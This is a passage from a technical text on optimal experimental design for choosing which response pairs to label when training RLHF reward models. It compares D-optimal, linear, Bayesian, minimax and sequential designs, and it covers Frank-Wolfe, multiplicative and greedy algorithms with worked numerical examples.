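Requiring both responses to answer the same prompt has a similar effect, because the prompt largely determines some of the features. The covariance of the features splits into two parts,

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \Sigma_{\text{between}},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance among responses to one prompt and $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the prompts' average features. For rewards that are close together, random pairs from the same prompt have an information matrix of about $\tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{within}}$, while random pairs from different prompts have $\tfrac12(\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \Sigma_{\text{between}})$. The cross-prompt matrix is at least as large in every direction, which makes this one of the rare cases where the Loewner order ranks two designs.

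Suppose a feature records whether a response contains computer code, and that 95% of the responses to half of the prompts contain code, compared with 5% of the responses to the other half. The feature's total variance is 0.25, but its variance within a prompt is only 0.0475, so same-prompt pairs need about 5.3 times as many labels to estimate its weight as precisely as pairs drawn without regard to prompt. An experimenter using partial profiles can rotate the attributes so that each one varies in some comparisons, but no choice of same-prompt pairs can make a feature vary if it is constant within every prompt.

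Larger reward differences can cancel the advantage of cross-prompt pairs. If a clear answer to an easy question almost always beats a confused answer to a hard one, the outcome variance is close to zero and the label provides almost no information. In the single-feature calculation, larger reward differences help when same-prompt differences are well below 2.4 and hurt once they exceed it. A developer who selects cross-prompt pairs therefore has more reason to check the predicted probabilities than one who uses same-prompt pairs.

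The comparison also assumes that the features capture everything about a prompt that affects the reward. Suppose instead that each prompt adds its own unknown constant. The constant cancels in a same-prompt pair, but a cross-prompt pair contains the difference between two constants, which the developer has to estimate along with the weights. Information from $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ then no longer helps, because a difference between prompts could come from the features or from the constants. Cross-prompt labels are then no better than same-prompt labels for ranking responses to the same prompt, and are usually somewhat worse. Which assumption is closer to the truth is an empirical question. Shen and colleagues report that cross-prompt comparisons made labelling considerably more efficient in their experiments.

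## Designing before the rewards are known

The information matrix contains the outcome variances, which depend on the rewards, so computing the best design exactly requires knowing the rewards that the developer is collecting labels to estimate. Chernoff described this problem for nonlinear models in 1953 and proposed the locally optimal design, which is best at one assumed value of the unknown parameters.

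A design based on wrong assumptions about the rewards can require more labels than uniform random pairing. Suppose a developer believes that items A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The D-optimal design then spends half of the labels comparing A with B and half comparing B with C. If B's reward is actually 4 and A's is 2, this design compares the best item with each of the others, and its D-efficiency drops from 1 to 0.41. Uniform random pairing has a D-efficiency of 0.77 whichever item is best.

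### Assuming that all rewards are equal

The remedy that needs the least knowledge is to assume that all rewards are equal. The outcome variances then drop out of the criterion, as in the method of Guo and colleagues, and the D-optimal design maximises $\log\det V(w)$, where

$$V(w) = \sum_k w_k\, x_k x_k^\top .$$

This linear design requires only the features, so the developer can choose all the pairs before buying any labels. For separate items, it is the same as uniform random pairing.

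When rewards depend on features, a linear design can be worse than uniform random pairing. In the earlier example with weights of 2 on accuracy and politeness, the linear design uses only the two mirror-image pairs and has a D-efficiency of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for uniform pairing.

The largest possible loss depends on the most lopsided pair. Let $\kappa$ be the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ in the pool. Every outcome variance lies between $1/\kappa$ and $1/4$, so in the Loewner order

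$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\,V(w) \;\preceq\; M(w,\theta) \;\preceq\; \frac14\, V(w).$$

The linear design has the largest determinant of $V$, so its D-efficiency is at least $4/\kappa$. For a reward difference of $u$, the Bradley-Terry model gives $1/(p(1-p)) = 2 + e^{u} + e^{-u}$, so $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest reward difference.

| Largest reward difference | Win probability of the favourite | $\kappa$ | Guaranteed D-efficiency of the linear design |
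|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 57 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 2,983 | 0.001 |

This guarantee is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every label came from the most lopsided pair. In the accuracy and politeness example, it is only 0.07.

The same inequality brings $\kappa$ into error bounds. An analysis that uses only $V$ must bound the variance of an estimated reward difference by $\kappa\, x_0^\top V^{-1}x_0/n$, so the bound on the standard error grows with $\sqrt\kappa$. Increasing the largest reward difference from near 0, where $\kappa$ is 4, to 8 multiplies the standard error bound by 27. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) defines $\kappa$ more cautiously, as the maximum over all pairs and all weight vectors that its assumptions allow.

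### Guarantees for linear designs

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the linear design to lists. Each of $L$ questions has $K$ answers, and an annotator ranks all the answers to a chosen question. The rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, in which the annotator picks each answer as the best with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

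Let $A_i$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences of all pairs in list $i$. The design is a probability distribution $\pi$ over lists that maximises $\log\det V_\pi$, where $V_\pi = \sum_i \pi_i A_iA_i^\top$. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a matrix version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, which shows that the same distribution minimises

$$\max_i\ \operatorname{tr}(A_i^\top V_\pi^{-1}A_i),$$

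that the minimum is $d$, and that some optimal design uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ lists. To avoid the unknown outcome variances, they replace the terms that depend on $\theta$ with a lower bound. They assume that the weight vector and all feature vectors have length at most 1. No reward difference can then exceed 2, so for pairs $\kappa$ is at most 9.5, and their bounds absorb it into an unspecified constant.

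With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of squared errors for the worst list is at most of order

$$\frac{K^6\,(d^2 + d\log(1/\delta))}{n}.$$

For pairs, the error falls in proportion to $d^2/n$. A second bound limits the expected number of misordered pairs to the sum, over all pairs, of $\exp(-\Delta^2 n/(CK^4d) + d)$, where $\Delta$ is the pair's reward difference and $C$ is a constant. Because of the added $d$, this bound is uninformative until $n$ exceeds $CK^4d^2/\Delta^2$. With two answers ($K=2$), 36 features and a reward difference of 0.5, that is about $83{,}000\,C$ labels.

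Both results are worst-case bounds. To show that uniform sampling can do worse, Mukherjee and colleagues construct an extreme case of the rare-feature problem, a pool in which only one of the $L$ lists gives information about a certain feature. Uniform sampling gives that list $1/L$ of the queries, whereas the optimal design gives it half.

Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments also show a gain over uniform sampling, with far smaller budgets than the ranking bound would require. They took 2,000 questions with two answers each from Anthropic's preference data and reduced the text embeddings to 36 features. With 300 labels, the design matched the lowest ranking error that its closest competitors, including uniform sampling, reached with 1,000. On 2,000 questions with five answers each from the Nectar dataset, it matched with 150 rankings what the closest competitor achieved with 500. In both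 cases, however, they simulated the annotators' answers from a Plackett-Luce model fitted to the dataset, so the model was correct by construction. They also tried a more adaptive design and found no benefit for pairs.

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) make the same assumptions about vector lengths and use the same linear criterion, but they judge the design by the responses the fitted model selects. For each prompt, the model selects the response with the highest estimated reward. The simple regret is the largest gap, over all prompts, between the reward of the best response and that of the selected one. Their procedure computes an approximate design with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, sends all the pairs to annotators in one batch and fits the weights once.

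With $n \ge d^2$ labels, the expected regret is at most

$$\frac{30(d+2)}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\log\frac{4n+1}{d^{\,1-1/d}}} + \frac{31}{\sqrt n}.$$

Scheid and colleagues also prove that if $d \ge 16$, every method has regret of at least $e^{-5}d/(4\sqrt n)$ for some pool and weights. The two bounds match up to constants and a logarithmic factor, so no method can improve on the rate $d/\sqrt n$ in the worst case. The upper bound's constants are too large for planning a budget. With ten features, it takes about 400,000 labels for the bound to fall below 2, the largest regret possible under the assumptions. Neither bound shows whether the design beats uniform pairing, which may do just as well on an ordinary pool.

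The design also requires the whole pool in advance. If prompts arrive one at a time and the developer must choose a pair for each as it arrives, Scheid and colleagues show that an unfavourable sequence of prompts can keep the regret above a constant for every algorithm.

### Running a pilot

A developer who can collect some labels before choosing the rest of the comparisons can estimate the outcome variances instead of assuming them. In a two-stage design, the developer chooses pairs for a pilot sample by uniform pairing or a linear design, collects their labels, fits the model, and calculates the outcome variances from the estimated rewards. The developer then allocates the remaining labels to the pairs that make the combined data as informative as possible.

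If the rewards are again 4, 2 and 0 and the budget is 300 labels, a pilot of 60 labels, 20 on each pair, estimates the difference between neighbouring rewards with a standard error of about 0.65, so it will rarely get the order wrong. Putting the other 240 labels on the two neighbouring pairs gives the combined design a D-efficiency of 0.96, compared with 0.77 for uniform pairing throughout. A pilot of 150 labels would lower the final efficiency to 0.89 because it would put too many labels on the lopsided pair, 4 and 0.

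A small pilot can also produce infinite estimates. In about 11% of pilots with 60 labels, the top item wins all 40 of its comparisons or the bottom item loses all of its own, so the maximum-likelihood estimates are infinite. Under these estimates, further labels on the item would appear to add no information, when it needs more of them. Penalizing large rewards prevents this mistake, as does keeping some labels on every pair that the pilot has not clearly shown to be lopsided.

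### Redesigning after each batch

A sequential design repeats the second stage many times. After each label or batch, the developer refits the model and updates the outcome variances. Early mistakes then matter less, but annotators must return each batch before the developer can choose the next. Scheid and colleagues consider feedback after every single label unrealistic and suggest batches as a compromise.

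The method of Das and colleagues, active preference optimization (APO), keeps a running information matrix $H$, which is the sum of $p(1-p)xx^\top$ over the labels so far, evaluated at the current estimate, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. It chooses the pair with the largest $x^\top H^{-1}x$, the pair whose reward difference is least certain. If the weight vector has length at most $S$ and the features have length at most 1, the reward lost on the worst prompt is, with high probability, at most of order

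$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms and powers of $S$. An earlier analysis by Mehta and colleagues had $\kappa$ in place of $\sqrt\kappa$. The improvement matters because the number of labels needed to guarantee a given error now grows with $\kappa$ rather than $\kappa^2$. But $\kappa$ itself can grow like $e^{2S}$, so this is still a worst-case bound and can be very loose.

Das and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling can fail. Their example has $N$ prompts with one pair of responses each. The feature difference is $(1, 0)$ for every pair except one, where it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights make the first response better by $\log(N-1)$ on every prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels drawn uniformly, there is at least a 90% chance that the exceptional prompt is never sampled and the first response wins every comparison. The fitted weights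 then point along the first feature, and the model picks the wrong response to the exceptional prompt, losing 9.2 units of reward. One label on each kind of pair would almost certainly have been enough to get both right.

This result relies on a narrow example in which the favourite in every pair wins 9,999 times out of 10,000 and the budget is much smaller than the number of prompts. The error affects a single prompt, which matters only because the measure is the worst case. The example also makes $\kappa$ about 100 million, so APO's bound is uninformative there.

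The practical version of APO works in batches and replaces $H$ with the matrix that omits the outcome variances, because that matrix takes less computation to update. If the features stay fixed, its choices don't depend on the labels, so the developer could compute them all in advance. It is then a greedy linear design, and the experiments by Das and colleagues are evidence for linear designs rather than for learning from earlier labels.

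In those experiments, a reward model based on GPT-2 learned to prefer positive film reviews, using pairs drawn from a pool of 5,000. APO gave a more accurate reward model with 5% of the pairs than random selection did with 40%. On Anthropic's data, where each method used 2,000 labels, the language model trained with APO's reward model produced the better response in 60% of cases, compared with 40% for the one trained with random selection's. For that test, Das and colleagues assembled a pool of 8,000 pairs, 4,500 of them close to ties, and they note that random sampling is more likely to do badly in such a setting.

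#### Choosing the annotator as well as the pair

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) argue in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that designs like those of Mukherjee and Scheid need not be optimal because they leave out the outcome variance. The accuracy and politeness example supports this objection. Liu, Shi and Sun include this variance in their design and choose the annotator and the pair together.

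Their model gives each annotator a rationality $\beta$ for each topic, and the first response wins with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top x)$. An annotator with $\beta = 0$ answers at random, while one with a large $\beta$ almost always chooses the response with the higher reward. One label adds $\beta^2p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ to the information matrix $H$. By the matrix determinant lemma, the determinant grows most for the pair and annotator with the largest value of

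$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)\;x^\top H^{-1}x .$$

Without $\beta$, this is the left-hand side of the equivalence theorem's D-condition, up to a factor of the number of labels. APO's score lacks the factor $p(1-p)$ for the candidate pair, so it can be high for pairs whose reward difference is uncertain only because one response nearly always wins.

Liu and colleagues prove that a less rational annotator can be more informative than a more rational one. For a fixed pair with reward difference $u$, the information is largest when $\beta u$ is 2.40, by the same calculation as for a single feature. If the difference is 4, an annotator with $\beta = 0.6$ provides 1.6 times as much information as one with $\beta = 1$, and about 20 times as much as one with $\beta = 2$. The less rational annotator sometimes chooses the worse response, and the frequency of these choices can be used to estimate $u$.

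Liu and colleagues assume that the features, weights and rationalities are bounded, that the rationalities are known, and that the optimal information matrix is invertible. As the number of labels grows with $d$ fixed,

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta - \theta) \to N\big(0,\, M(w^*,\theta)^{-1}\big),$$

where $w^*$ is the D-optimal design over pairs and annotators for the true weights. In the limit, not knowing the rewards therefore costs nothing. The theorem also supplies what the classical argument lacks, a normal approximation for labels chosen in response to earlier ones. It does not say how many labels are enough, but it implies a gain over random selection whenever the random design is not itself D-optimal.

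Their simulation had five features, 20 annotators, 10,000 candidate pairs and 1,000 labels. They report the determinant of the covariance. The fifth root of the ratio between two methods' determinants gives the ratio of labels the methods would need for equal precision. They then tested the methods on PRISM, using 3,072 features from the language model Gemma-7b-it and up to 5,000 labels. Each reward model chose among two to four existing responses to a question, and its score was the average human rating of the responses it chose.

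| What the method selects | Labels needed in the simulation, relative to joint selection | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair and annotator together | 1 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Pair only, with outcome variance | 1.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pair only, linear design | 2.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Pair only, APO | 2.2 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Annotator only | 3.4 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
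| Neither (random) | 8.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, random selection needs more than five times as many labels as choosing pairs with the outcome variance included, and the linear design needs about 1.6 times as many. But even with joint selection, the average error in the weights is no smaller than if every weight were set to zero.

On PRISM, choosing pairs alone brings no clear gain. The version with the outcome variance scores below random selection at both batch sizes, and APO scores lower still. The theorem assumes many labels and few parameters, but here there are fewer than two labels per weight. Selecting pairs and annotators jointly beats random selection by 1.0 and 0.5 points. However, Liu and colleagues estimated the annotators' rationalities from preference data before selection, and a developer without such data would have to pay to collect it.

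Choosing labels in batches of 50 instead of one at a time reduced the time for one run of the simulation from 1,001 seconds to 28. The batch version simply takes the highest-scoring candidates, which may be near-duplicates of each other.

### Averaging over a prior or guarding against the worst case

If the labels must all go out at once, the developer can still account for uncertainty about the rewards. A Bayesian design describes it with a prior distribution and maximises the average criterion,

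$$\mathbb E_\theta\big[\log\det M(w,\theta)\big].$$

Chaloner and Verdinelli's 1995 review of Bayesian experimental design presents this as a large-sample approximation to the expected information gain. In practice the developer averages over perhaps a hundred weight vectors drawn from the prior, which multiplies the computation by that number. The criterion remains concave in the design weights, so the equivalence theorem still applies, with the left-hand side averaged over the prior.

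For separate items, a prior helps only if it distinguishes between them. Suppose the developer knows that the rewards are 4, 2 and 0 but considers every order equally likely. Relabelling the items then leaves the average criterion unchanged, so uniform pairing is optimal by the same argument as for equal rewards. Old ratings or a weaker reward model can provide information that distinguishes the items. Glickman and Jensen applied this idea to tournaments in 2005, using earlier results to choose the pairings that maximise expected information gain about the players.

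A minimax design requires only a range for the parameters and maximises the lowest efficiency over that range. Shah and colleagues recommend comparison graphs based on the same idea, applied to the worst-case error.

To compare these remedies, suppose there is one feature, its weight is either 1 or 4, and the feature differences in the pool are spread evenly between 0 and 3.

| Design | Feature difference | Efficiency if the weight is 1 | Efficiency if the weight is 4 |
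|---|---|---|---|
| Assume equal rewards | 3.0 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| Assume a weight of 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.014 |
| Assume a weight of 4 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Average over both weights, equally likely | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Best worst case with one feature difference | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Uniform random pairing | 0 to 3 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Assuming too large a weight multiplies the labels needed by about 5, compared with 70 for assuming too small a weight. Too large a weight leads to pairs whose feature differences are too small, and information falls only with the square of the difference. Too small a weight leads to differences that are too large, where information falls exponentially. It is therefore safer to guess high. Uniform pairing is a reasonable hedge here because it includes feature differences of every size, and it is far better than either wrong guess.

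The Bayesian and minimax designs protect only against possibilities that the developer has considered. A confident prior centered on the wrong rewards fails in the same way as a wrong guess, and a very wide range of rewards lets an implausible extreme determine the minimax design.

### Putting labels where the ranking is in doubt

All the designs so far aim for precise weights or reward differences. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model mainly has to get the sign of each difference right. A wide confidence interval does no harm if it lies entirely above zero, whereas a narrow one that contains zero leaves the better response in doubt. They therefore choose the design that minimises

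$$\rho(w) = \max_k \frac{x_k^\top M(w,\theta)^{-1}x_k}{(\theta^\top x_k)^2},$$

the largest squared ratio of standard error to reward difference, apart from the factor $1/n$. Write $\rho^*$ for its minimum.

Suppose there are 100 features, 99 with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 0.1, and 100 pairs, each differing by 1 in a different feature. The developer wants the standard error of each estimated reward difference to be at most half the true difference. This takes about 20 labels for each pair with a true difference of 1 and 1,600 for the pair with a difference of 0.1, or about 3,600 in total. Uniform pairing, which is also D-optimal here, would take about 160,000 because it gives every pair the same number of labels. Zhao and Jun prove a general version of this comparison. With $d$ features and a smallest weight of $\epsilon$, a rule based only on uncertainty, like APO's, needs on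 the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms.

Since $\rho^*$ depends on the unknown weights, their algorithm starts with a linear design as a pilot and then proceeds in rounds. Each round computes a new design from the latest estimate and drops the pairs whose estimated difference is clearly away from zero. The confidence bound in the proof does not apply when pairs are chosen based on earlier labels, so the algorithm then relabels all the pairs selected in the rounds and fits the model to the new labels alone.

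With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm ranks every pair correctly. The leading term in its label count is $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors. This bound is instance-dependent, so it is smaller for pools that are easy to rank. The guarantee assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that no pair is exactly tied. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the label count of any method with the same guarantee. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the leading term is at most $1/(8p(1-p))$ times this lower bound, with $p$ evaluated at the largest reward difference. That factor is 1.2 for a difference of 2, 7 for a difference of 4 and over 370 for a difference of 8.

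The size of the pilot is still proportional to $\kappa$. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs, 15 features and reward differences of up to 1, the formula for a 5% failure probability gives a pilot of about six million labels. Zhao and Jun instead used a pilot of 75 labels. With this smaller pilot, their method had determined the sign of the reward difference for more pairs than random sampling and four other methods had, at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels.

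They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which labels the pair with the largest value of

$$D(x) - |\hat\theta^\top x|,$$

where $D(x)$ is the half-width of the confidence interval for the reward difference. On Anthropic's data, with features from a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and batches of 50, this rule gave more accurate reward models than the same five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. When the reward models chose among eight responses to each prompt, the advantage over D-optimal selection was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals for the comparisons included zero. Zhao and Jun explain D-optimality's slower progress late in training by saying that it does not use the labels, but the formula they give for it contains outcome variances estimated from them.

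A design may not need to determine the sign of every reward difference. In the example with 100 features, 44% of the labels go to a pair whose responses differ by 0.1 in reward, so annotators prefer the better one only 52.5% of the time. Scheid and colleagues chose regret as their measure partly because reward gaps can be arbitrarily small. A developer who only wants good responses can accept a mistake on such a pair and stop labelling it once the difference is known to be small.

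## Computing a design from a large pool of pairs

Computing each design so far means solving an optimisation problem with one weight per candidate pair. $N$ responses form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so 1,000 responses give 499,500 pairs and 15,000 give 112 million. Comparing only responses to the same prompt keeps the pool much smaller. The earlier example has 8,000 responses and 28,000 same-prompt pairs, but it would have 32 million pairs if any two responses could be compared.

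The problem is convex and comparatively easy to solve if the weights are continuous, meaning they can take any value. Choosing a fixed number of pairs and labelling each once is a combinatorial problem. The number of ways to choose 5,000 pairs out of 28,000 has about 5,700 digits, and Guo and colleagues note that finding the best choice is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Continuous weights suit a developer who can label each chosen pair several times. With thousands of features and few labels, it is usually better to select the pairs directly.

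### The Frank-Wolfe method

Frank and Wolfe published a general method for such convex problems in 1956, and Fedorov and Wynn later developed it for optimal design. Let

$$s_k = p_k(1-p_k)\,x_k^\top M^{-1}x_k$$

be the sensitivity of pair $k$, the left-hand side of the equivalence theorem's D-condition. The method then works as follows:

1. Start from any design with an invertible information matrix.
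2. Compute the sensitivity of every pair in the pool.
3. Stop if the largest sensitivity is close enough to $d$.
4. Otherwise, move a share $\alpha$ of the labels to the pair with the largest sensitivity, multiply all the other weights by $1-\alpha$, and return to step 2.

The best step size has a closed form. Moving a share $\alpha$ to a pair with sensitivity $s$ multiplies the determinant by $(1-\alpha)^{d-1}(1-\alpha+\alpha s)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

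$$\alpha = \frac{s-d}{d\,(s-1)} .$$

Scheid and colleagues stop when the largest sensitivity of their linear design is at most $1.5d$, which ensures a D-efficiency of at least two thirds on the linear criterion.

Each step adds at most one new pair, so a design that starts with a few pairs stays sparse. But bad pairs lose weight slowly, since each step removes only a fraction $\alpha$ of a pair's weight. Some variants also take weight directly from the pair with the lowest sensitivity.

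For A-optimality, the method picks the pair with the largest $p_k(1-p_k)\,x_k^\top M^{-2}x_k$ and stops when this value is close to $\operatorname{tr}M^{-1}$. The best step size solves a quadratic equation.

### The multiplicative algorithm

The multiplicative algorithm adjusts all the weights at once:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\,\frac{s_k}{d}.$$

Pairs with a sensitivity above $d$ gain weight and those below $d$ lose it. The new weights still sum to one, because the weighted average of the sensitivities is always $d$. The determinant never decreases, and the algorithm uses the same stopping test as Frank-Wolfe.

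Take three items with rewards 4, 2 and 0, and start from uniform weights. The sensitivities are 2.62 for each neighbouring pair and 0.76 for the outer pair, against a threshold of $d = 2$. The neighbouring weights become $\tfrac13 \times 2.62/2 = 0.44$ and the outer weight becomes $\tfrac13 \times 0.76/2 = 0.13$. This single step raises the D-efficiency from 0.77 to 0.92. Frank-Wolfe can only add weight to one of the two neighbouring pairs at a time, so it alternates between them and makes slower progress:

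| Steps from uniform weights | D-efficiency, Frank-Wolfe | D-efficiency, multiplicative algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In this example, a variant of Frank-Wolfe that can remove weight would drop the outer pair and reach the optimum in one step. The multiplicative algorithm cuts the outer pair's weight by about two thirds per step but never to zero, so the developer has to delete negligible weights at the end. The algorithm must also start with a positive weight on every pair, because a weight of zero stays at zero.

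The A-optimal version multiplies each weight by the square root of its A-sensitivity, $p_k(1-p_k)\,x_k^\top M^{-2}x_k$, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. Without the square root, the algorithm can cycle forever. For example, suppose three items have reward gaps of 2 and 4 between neighbours, and only the neighbouring pairs are labelled. Starting from equal shares, the algorithm without the square root would move to 14% and 86%, then back to equal shares. Taking the square root gives the optimal 29% and 71% in one step.

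For small pools, a general convex solver is enough. For separate items, there are also specialised solvers. Röttger and colleagues show that finding a D-optimal Bradley-Terry design is equivalent to fitting a certain Gaussian graphical model, and the R package graphicalExtremes already has a solver for that problem. The solver works with the effective resistances and starts with each one at the largest value the optimality condition allows.

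### Rounding the weights to whole labels

Suppose the design gives positive weight to $\ell$ pairs and the budget is $n$ labels. A safe way to round is to assign $(n-\ell)w_k$ labels, rounded up, to pair $k$. Rounding up adds less than one label per pair, so the total stays below $n$. Each pair receives at least a fraction $1-\ell/n$ of its intended $nw_k$ labels, so the efficiency relative to the continuous design is at least $1-\ell/n$. With 36 features, some optimal design uses at most 666 pairs, so with 5,000 labels the efficiency is at least about 0.87, even before the leftover labels are assigned.

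Scheid and colleagues round $nw_k$ up instead, which can exceed the budget by one label per pair. Their algorithm also starts Frank-Wolfe from uniform weights over the whole pool, and the later steps shrink these weights but never make them zero. As written, the procedure would therefore label every pair in a pool of 28,000, whatever the budget. A developer can avoid this by starting from a small set of pairs or deleting negligible weights before rounding.

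Another option is to draw pairs at random, using the design weights as probabilities, but this can leave some pairs in the design without labels. Suppose there are 100 features and the optimal design splits the labels equally over 100 pairs, each differing in one feature. With 500 labels, rounding would give each pair five, but random draws have a 48% chance of missing at least one pair, which leaves the reward weight of its feature unmeasured.

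No rounding method works well if the design has more pairs than the budget has labels. With 768 features, a D-optimal design needs at least 768 pairs and may use many thousands.

### Greedy selection and rank-one updates

Greedy selection avoids rounding by adding one pair at a time. Let $H$ be the total information from the labels chosen so far, and let $z = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,x$, so that a new label adds $zz^\top$. The matrix determinant lemma states that

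$$\det(H+zz^\top) = \det H\,\big(1+z^\top H^{-1}z\big).$$

The gain in $\log\det H$ is therefore $\log(1+z^\top H^{-1}z)$, and the best next pair for D-optimality is the one with the largest $z^\top H^{-1}z$. The Sherman-Morrison formula then updates the inverse without a new matrix inversion:

$$(H+zz^\top)^{-1} = H^{-1} - \frac{H^{-1}zz^\top H^{-1}}{1+z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

Taking the trace of both sides gives the rule for A-optimality, which is to choose the pair that most reduces the sum of the variances:

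$$\operatorname{tr}H^{-1} - \operatorname{tr}(H+zz^\top)^{-1} = \frac{z^\top H^{-2}z}{1+z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

Updating the inverse takes about $d^2$ operations, while recomputing it takes about $d^3$. Scoring the pool takes the most computation, because each pair also requires about $d^2$ operations and there may be millions of pairs.

Guo and colleagues reduce this cost by using the fact that the pairs share the same $N$ responses. They omit the outcome variances, so $z$ is simply the feature difference. Factorise the inverse as $H^{-1} = U^\top U$. The score of the pair $(i,j)$ is then

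$$x^\top H^{-1}x = \lVert U\phi_i - U\phi_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of response $i$. The algorithm transforms each response once and then only has to measure distances, so the best pair consists of the two transformed responses that are furthest apart.

It can save even more by updating the old scores. After the algorithm selects a pair with difference $x_*$, it computes $v = H^{-1}x_*/\sqrt{1+x_*^\top H^{-1}x_*}$ from the old inverse and a single number $v^\top\phi_i$ for each response. Every score then changes by

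$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} - \big(v^\top\phi_i - v^\top\phi_j\big)^2 .$$

| Method | Operations per selected pair | With 15,000 responses and 400 features |
|---|---|---|
| Score every pair from scratch | $N^2d^2/2$ | 18 trillion |
| Transform the responses and measure distances | $Nd^2 + N^2d/2$ | 47 billion |
| Update the old scores | $Nd + N^2/2$ | 0.12 billion |

The same update works with outcome variances if they stay fixed while the batch is chosen. The algorithm uses $z_*$ instead of $x_*$ to compute $v$ and multiplies each pair's score by its own $p(1-p)$. Refitting the model changes the outcome variances, so the scores must then be recomputed from scratch. Guo and colleagues leave the extension to A-optimality open, but the distance method applies directly because $x^\top H^{-2}x$ is the squared distance between $H^{-1}\phi_i$ and $H^{-1}\phi_j$.

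### Diminishing gains and what they guarantee

Adding a label never decreases $H$, so it never increases $H^{-1}$ or the D-gain of any other pair. The D-criterion is therefore submodular, meaning that a pair adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if a criterion is submodular and adding a pair never lowers it, greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the largest possible increase.

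This follows from comparing the current selection with the best set of $n$ pairs. Adding that whole set would close the gap to the optimum. Because gains diminish, at least one of its pairs would close at least $1/n$ of the gap alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $n$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/n)^n$ of the original, which is less than $1/e$.

This guarantee is much weaker than a D-efficiency of 0.63, because it applies to the increase in the log determinant. Suppose the best batch increases the $d$th root of the determinant 100-fold. The greedy batch is then guaranteed to increase it only $100^{0.63}$-fold, or about 18-fold, which is 18% of the best value. If the best batch increases it a million-fold, the guarantee is 0.6%. Greedy selection usually does much better, and the lower bound on efficiency from the equivalence theorem is a more useful check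 of a finished batch.

The A-criterion is not submodular in general. Suppose earlier labels have left a variance of 10 for the weight on accuracy and 1 for the weight on length, with no correlation between the two estimates. A label with $z = (1, 3)$, which depends on both weights, reduces the total variance by $109/20 = 5.5$. If a label with $z = (0, 3)$ is added first, it lowers the variance for length to 0.1, and the label with $z = (1, 3)$ then reduces the total variance by $100.09/11.9 = 8.4$. This reduction is larger because the uncertainty about the label's outcome now comes mostly from the accuracy weight. The label's D-gain falls from 3.0 to 2.5. Greedy selection may still find good A-optimal batches, but the 63% guarantee does not apply.

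Diminishing gains also allow a shortcut called lazy greedy selection. Since a pair's D-gain never rises, its old score is an upper bound on its current one. The algorithm sorts the pairs by their latest scores and recomputes only the top pair's score. If that score is still higher than the next one in the list, the algorithm selects the pair without rescoring the others. For A-optimality, this shortcut can miss the best pair because an old score may be too low.

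### The starting ridge and near-duplicate pairs

Greedy algorithms start from $H = \lambda I$ so that the information matrix is invertible from the first step. The ridge $\lambda$ is a small positive number that acts like a normal prior on the weights. Guo and colleagues set it to about $10^{-5}$ times the average length of the feature vectors.

The size of the ridge affects which pairs the algorithm chooses. With a tiny ridge, any direction without labels has an enormous variance, so the algorithm uses each of the first $d$ labels on a new direction, even if responses hardly differ in it. A larger ridge prevents this. If the available labels can add only a tenth of $\lambda$ to the information in some direction, they raise the log determinant by 0.095, and the algorithm will use its labels elsewhere. A developer who already has labels can include their information in the starting matrix,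 as Guo and colleagues do with earlier yes-or-no judgements of single items.

The update after each selection also keeps a batch diverse. Adding a pair with score $s = z^\top H^{-1}z$ to the batch lowers the score of an exact copy to $s/(1+s)$. A score of 9 drops to 0.9, while a pair that measures an unrelated direction keeps its full score. The batch version of Liu and colleagues' method ignores this effect because it takes the pairs with the highest initial scores. It would choose ten near-copies with a score of 9, which raise the log determinant by $\log 91 = 4.5$ in total, over ten unrelated pairs with a score of 8, which raise it by $10\log 9 = 22$.

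Near-duplicates matter less once there are many labels per feature. After 1,000 well-chosen labels on 36 features, a typical pair scores about 0.036, and choosing it lowers the score of an identical copy by only 3.5%. Near-duplicates are a serious problem for reward models with thousands of features. For these models, Shen and colleagues use a scoring shortcut, which the next section describes.

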